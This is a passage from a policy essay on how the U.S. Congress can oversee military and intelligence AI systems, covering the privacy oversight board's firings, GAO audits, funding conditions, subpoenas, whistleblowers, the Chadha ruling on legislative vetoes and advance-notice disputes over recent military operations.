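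Access to private companies could also be a problem. The existing board needs the attorney general's help to subpoena anyone outside the executive branch, and the attorney general works for the president. A new board would need its own subpoena power.

In January 2025 Trump fired two of the board's Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that he also fired the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, but The Record said her departure was already planned. One Republican remained, which left the board without a quorum. It could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work the board had already approved.

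In May Judge Walton, who had restricted the telephone searches in 2009, ruled the two dismissals illegal. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Members of Congress backed the fired officials in *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025), the court then postponed the case to await the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission.

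The Supreme Court sided with Trump on June 29, 2026, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of some independent agencies from dismissal. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the ruling covers agencies that exercise executive power. The privacy board mainly studies programs and gives advice, so its lawyers can argue that it does not exercise that power. The D.C. Circuit (2025) had suggested in a separate case the previous December that the old precedent might survive for agencies with "purely advisory functions."

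That argument may fail. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, the Court overrules it" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The appeal was apparently still undecided on November 13, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged judges to protect the board.

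Congress should therefore assume that a president can fire the members of any new board in the executive branch. It could limit the damage by letting staff open investigations without a quorum and letting members stay on until the Senate confirms their replacements, unless the president removes them. It could also put the experts in the legislative branch, where the president cannot fire them.

### Earlier and less formal contact

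Corin Stone, a former senior intelligence official, thinks committees can learn more by changing how they deal with agencies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community*, published by Just Security, she argues that overseers judge projects by fixed requirements, costs and schedules. These measures work fairly well for a satellite, but AI developers test ideas, drop some and change direction, so missing an early milestone may not mean a project has failed. She wants committees to track whether each version of a tool is more useful than the last.

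Stone proposes informal conversations twice a year between committee staff and the leaders of important AI projects, and occasional coffees for agency heads and legislators. Agencies would discuss problems before making final decisions. The committees would also hold formal closed briefings every six months. If agencies received more flexible funds, the committees would review spending every year.

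Early contact would let a committee ask about human control while engineers could still change a design. But Stone writes mainly about helping intelligence agencies adopt AI faster, and her proposal is risky when applied to weapons. Under it, the informal talks would not count as notifications, and committees could not use them later to reprimand an agency. Congress tried friendly, unrecorded conversations with the CIA before 1974, with poor results.

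The idea would work better if it applied only during development. Engineers should be able to admit that a prototype failed without facing a hearing. Once the military wants to use the system on real targets, the committee should receive a written notice that includes any serious problem raised in the informal talks.

Stone also recommends that committees organize staff by subject instead of by agency. This would suit AI well, because an aide who followed targeting software across the government could notice that two agencies had bought the same faulty model. An aide assigned to one agency might never find out.

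### Congress's own engineers

Few committees have staff to spare for this. House committees had half as many employees in 2017 as in 1985, and Senate committees had a fifth fewer, according to a study that Hathaway and colleagues cite. Limits on congressional salaries make it harder to hire people with advanced technical skills.

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. In 1988 the office studied the software for President Reagan's proposed missile shield, which would have had to operate largely on its own because an attack would happen so fast. The office concluded that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Because the Pentagon could not rehearse a full nuclear attack, legislators needed this kind of judgment from people who were not promoting the system.

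In 1995, a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which had about 140 permanent staff. Stone called for its revival in Just Security. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so bringing it back would mainly require funding. But its major studies often took a year or more, so a report on Maven could be out of date before it appeared. Committees would also need engineers who could answer questions within days.

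The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, is the easiest place to put staff for this oversight. It set up a science and technology team in 2019 and published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. In 2022 it reported that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects, not including classified ones. With more people and the right clearances, the science and technology team could test systems and sample targeting decisions, then brief the armed services and intelligence committees together, which would give them the same facts without a fight over jurisdiction.

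A president would also have less power over the GAO than over an executive board. The GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Because of that removal power, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that he cannot exercise executive power, so the GAO could not license weapons or order the military to switch one off. It could, however, give the armed services committees the evidence to do either through the NDAA.

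Congress would first have to decide what the GAO may see. A 2010 law reaffirmed the GAO's authority to audit intelligence agencies. The next year, the director of national intelligence told those agencies to cooperate except on "intelligence capabilities and activities," according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials could apply that exception to software that identifies targets in satellite images. A new law should name such software and give auditors access to its logs, test results and a working copy of the model.

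The auditors would still depend on Congress for money. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, though the final law kept it level.

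## What can Congress do when the executive does not comply?

The Pentagon would face no automatic consequence if it deployed a targeting tool without the notice that Gillibrand's Senate bill requires. The bill sets no fine for a missed notice and does not cut off the tool's funding. Most existing notification laws work the same way. The War Powers Resolution is a partial exception because its 60-day clock starts even if the president never sends the required report, but someone still has to enforce the limit.

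Courts have not enforced the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on military action. In 1999 President Clinton kept bombing Yugoslavia past the limit, and a group of House members sued. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case the next year because Congress had other ways to stop him, such as cutting off the money. Cassidy and Swick (2026), in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, conclude that Congress cannot legally force a disobedient executive to follow its statutes and must rely on appropriations, oversight and even impeachment. That is a little too strong, because judges have sometimes ordered officials to obey congressional subpoenas, but it is close to how things work in practice.

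### Money

Congress can end an operation by refusing to pay for it. In June 1973 it voted to stop the bombing of Cambodia, and President Nixon vetoed the bill. He still needed a spending bill, so he accepted a compromise that cut off funds for combat in Indochina on August 15, and the bombing stopped that day.

Few legislators would cut off a whole operation over a late notice, but they can make funding depend on the notice. A 2014 spending law barred the Pentagon from using its money to transfer prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay unless it told several committees 30 days ahead. The condition did not stop the Obama administration from trading five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl on May 31, 2014, and the administration only began telling the committees that day. The GAO found that the Pentagon had illegally spent $988,400 and had therefore also violated the Antideficiency Act, which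 forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not provided. Deliberate violations of that act can be crimes, but the Justice Department prosecuted no one.

Congress can impose a milder penalty by limiting officials' travel budgets. On December 16, 2025, Hegseth said that members of the armed services committees could watch the full video of the first boat strike, six days after the House voted to restrict his travel budget. The restriction may have helped persuade him, though he was also under heavy pressure from the press.

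*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) identifies many such travel limits in this year's Senate defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). One section would withhold a quarter of the research under secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon delivers a missile defense report required by the fiscal 2024 law. The section's title refers to a "further limitation," which suggests that an earlier penalty had not worked.

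The bill's main AI section has no comparable penalty. Another section would require the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days when it changes which models it plans to offer on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, but that section has no such penalty either. The drafters were willing to punish companies, however. Under a different section, AI vendors could face fines and canceled contracts for misusing government data.

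### Nominees, subpoenas and expiry dates

Senators can delay a nominee until the administration answers a question. The Obama administration had refused to give House members its legal memos on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, but when John Brennan needed the Senate intelligence committee's votes to become CIA director in March 2013, the White House let that committee's members read them. After Rand Paul delayed the confirmation vote with a long speech, Attorney General Eric Holder wrote that the president had no authority to use a drone to kill an American "not engaged in combat on American soil." The Senate confirmed Brennan the same day.

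These requests were narrow, and the White House wanted Brennan in the job. A broader demand failed in 2023, when Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions for months over a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions. He gave up without changing the policy. A president can also avoid the Senate for a time by appointing an acting official, as Trump did with Pulte.

Enforcing a subpoena is slow when an official resists. In 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a botched gun-trafficking investigation. The Justice Department, which he led, declined to prosecute him, so the House sued. A judge ordered the release of more documents in January 2016, more than three years after the contempt vote. The Pentagon's Maven software changes much faster than courts resolved that dispute.

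Committees may have more success getting records from companies than from the executive, though the executive can intervene. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for records of FBI wiretap requests, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule for either side and pushed them to negotiate. It later let committee staff check a sample of the original documents against the department's edited versions. The same compromise could work for targeting logs held by Palantir or another vendor.

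An expiry date on a legal authority forces the executive to ask Congress to renew it. Section 702's lapse in June gave leverage to critics of surveillance, even though collection continued. By contrast, Congress set no end date when it authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. Ravert notes that this authorization was still in effect more than 20 years later, and that presidents had used it to justify many kinds of actions.

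Who can renew an approval matters more than how long it lasts. Under the Senate defense bill, the Pentagon's verification of an autonomous weapon would last three years, and the Pentagon itself would then verify the weapon again. A "substantially similar variant" would count as verified without a separate review. Under Gillibrand's proposal, a three-year approval would end unless Congress passed another resolution.

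### Going public

Members of Congress can reveal secrets in official proceedings without facing prosecution. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the Constitution protected the reading, though not his later arrangement with a private publisher. A senator who revealed an AI system's classified test results in this way would be safe from prosecution but could lose a committee seat and the trust of colleagues.

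Whistleblowers can alert Congress to things it would not know to ask about. In August 2019 an intelligence official filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent. The law gave the acting director of national intelligence a week to send it to the intelligence committees, but he withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson told the committees it existed, the House committee subpoenaed it, and legislators received it on September 25. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, though the Senate acquitted him. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

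The Senate defense bill would give people who operate military AI a way to report doubts about its reliability "without fear of reprisal." Those reports would stay inside the Pentagon unless someone passed them on.

Ordinary conversations between Pentagon staff and Congress have become harder. On October 15, 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered Pentagon personnel, including the Joint Chiefs and regional commanders, to clear their dealings with Congress through the department's legislative affairs office. They wrote that unauthorized contacts, "no matter how well-intentioned," could undermine the department's goals. A spokesman said the policy would make answers more accurate and responsive.

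This argument has some merit, since contradictory answers are of little use to legislators. Critics in Congress replied that the policy would delay information and discourage candor. The order should not block whistleblowers, because it covers only people acting in their official capacity and a separate law protects service members who contact Congress on their own. But a committee aide can no longer call an engineer to ask how a test went, and committees often learn from such informal calls what to demand formally.

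One little-known response is a rule in Congress's yearly spending laws that bars paying the salary of an official who stops a federal employee from communicating with Congress. In 2004, the GAO concluded under this rule that the government should not have paid the salary of Thomas Scully, who ran Medicare, because he had threatened to fire an actuary for sharing cost estimates with legislators.

### What *INS v. Chadha* rules out

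For decades Congress also used the legislative veto. A law would give the executive a power but let one chamber, both chambers or a single committee cancel a particular use of it. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa. In 1974 an immigration judge let him stay, using a power that Congress had given the attorney general. Congress had also let either chamber veto such decisions, and the House vetoed this one in December 1975. The Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the veto was unconstitutional. The veto had altered the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, and the Court held that Congress can do that only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president to sign or veto.

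In his dissent in INS v. Chadha (1983), Justice Byron White warned that the ruling against legislative vetoes doomed nearly 200 statutory provisions. One was the part of the War Powers Resolution that let the two chambers order troops home without the president's signature. Congress now uses joint resolutions for this purpose. Trump vetoed one on Yemen in 2019 and another on Iran in 2020, and the Senate failed to override either veto.

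Gillibrand's joint resolution of approval meets *Chadha*'s test because it would go through both chambers and then to the president. He would have little reason to veto a resolution approving a weapon his own defense secretary had requested. A joint resolution of *disapproval* would be much weaker, because the president could veto it and an override would take two-thirds of both chambers.

As introduced, the Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would exempt some weapons even from the requirement for human judgment. Any one of the four defense committees could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days of a notice. Just Security describes the exempt weapons as continuously supervised, but the exemption in the bill's text covers weapons that nobody continuously monitors.

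This looks like the kind of legislative veto the Court struck down in INS v. Chadha. Supporters could argue that an objection changes nothing because the weapon stays under the ordinary rules, but the House could have said the same about Chadha, who stayed subject to ordinary deportation law. They could also argue that a weapon has no rights to violate, but the Court's reasoning also covered the duties of executive officials.

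Losing in court could leave Congress worse off. In *Chadha*, the justices removed the veto but left the attorney general's power in place. If a court did the same here, the secretary could exempt an unmonitored weapon just by sending a notice.

Committee vetoes survive by custom, because agencies want the committees' goodwill when they ask for next year's money. The Pentagon traditionally seeks the consent of four congressional committees before moving large sums between programs. In March 2019, however, it moved $1 billion toward border fencing even though the House Armed Services Committee had refused consent.

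The Senate Armed Services Committee dropped the objection clause when it put most of the Coons-Reed text into its defense bill. A waiting period would have been a sound replacement. The *Chadha* opinion distinguished legislative vetoes from "report and wait" laws, which delay an action to give Congress time to pass a law against it. During a 30-day wait, committee members could also object privately or threaten a program's funding.

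### Can a president delay notice?

Presidents argue that as commander in chief they control military operations and the secrets that protect them. On this view, a law requiring notice before a president thinks it safe could make him choose between obeying Congress and protecting lives. Obama's officials said a 30-day wait would have endangered Bergdahl. Trump made a similar claim about advance notice when he signed last year's defense law. Ravert adds that the Constitution's drafters changed Congress's power from "make war" to "declare war" so that presidents could respond to sudden attacks.

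Congress can answer that the Constitution also gives it the power to fund the armed forces and to make rules for their "Government and Regulation." A notice rule still lets the president decide whether to fight or use a weapon. The Supreme Court has enforced Congress's limits in wartime. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), it held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship under a presidential order that went beyond what Congress had authorized. In the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at "its lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will.

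No court has decided whether Congress can require advance notice of a military operation. The president's argument against giving advance notice seems strongest when a raid is hours away and a leak could get troops killed. It does little to justify a late report on an operation that has already ended.

### What Congress heard in 2025 and 2026

The administration treated Congress quite differently from one operation to the next.

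| Operation | Beforehand | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, June 21, 2025 | Republican leaders knew; Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer got a short call without details | A War Powers report two days later; a briefing for all senators on June 26 |
| Boat strikes, from September 2, 2025 | No publicly known notice | A War Powers report on September 4; in October, a briefing for Republican senators only |
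| Raid to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, January 3, 2026 | None | Calls after the raid; a briefing for leaders on January 5 and for all members on January 7 |
| War with Iran, from February 28, 2026 | A Gang of Eight briefing on February 24; on the day of the attack, calls that reached seven of the eight, according to the White House | A War Powers report on March 2 |

The June 2025 report met the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour deadline, as did the first reports on the boat strikes and the Iran war. The resolution also requires presidents to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance," but does not specify whom they must consult. Covert action law did not require presidents to notify the Gang of Eight of openly acknowledged military operations.

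After the Maduro raid, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was not the kind of mission the administration could announce to Congress in advance, and Trump said Congress tends to leak. Rubio's point is reasonable, because the raid depended on the weather and on where Maduro was that night. Trump's is less convincing, because Hegseth's own Signal messages about the Yemen strikes had reached a journalist whom a colleague had added to the chat by mistake. The administration also warned the Gang of Eight before the much larger attack on Iran, with no publicly known harm to the operation. Although fear of leaks can justify telling fewer people, it doesn't explain choosing them by party.

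Critics also complained that they had received incomplete or wrong information. Schumer said officials had assured him three times that they were not seeking regime change in Venezuela. The first report on the boat strikes did not mention that a second strike had killed two survivors. Committee leaders saw the video in December, after the *Washington Post* had reported the killings. Representative Sara Jacobs said that Pentagon officials told House members in October that they did not need to identify the people aboard a boat before attacking it.

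Congress got some concessions by threatening to act. On January 8 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution against further military action in Venezuela. Rubio then assured wavering Republicans that no American troops remained there, and he agreed to testify. Two Republicans switched sides, and Vice President JD Vance broke a tie to block the resolution on January 14. Another attempt to limit the war with Iran failed in September, according to Cassidy and Swick. They write that many Republicans fear Trump will oppose them in primaries, where several incumbents he opposed lost this year.

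### What this means for AI notices

A notice about an AI system should be easier to send on time than a notice about a raid, because it would describe tests, permitted uses and safeguards rather than where troops will land that night. Some of those details could help an enemy, but the Pentagon could classify the notice.

The Pentagon could still use the war with Iran to justify skipping the reviews altogether. The Senate bill's AI section ends with a provision that nothing in it prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of AI in a crisis or war, which Pentagon lawyers could cite. Congress should replace that provision with a short emergency delay, such as the 48 hours in Gillibrand's bill.

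A missed notice about an AI system would also be harder to spot. Legislators learn of a bombing from the news within hours, but they might never hear that a new model had started ranking targets. With a list of systems in use, the committees could see which notices were overdue.

Congress could bar the Pentagon from spending money to operate a covered system until the committees were notified of it. The Bergdahl case shows that a president might break such a rule, but that case involved a single transfer of detainees. The military pays to run its software month after month, so each payment made without notice would be a new violation, and the officials who approve the payments would have a personal reason to ask for the notice.

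In a memorandum of June 5, Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Arms Control Association reports. Hegseth already has a duty to explain such a change to Congress within 30 days, but he will face no automatic penalty if he misses the deadline.
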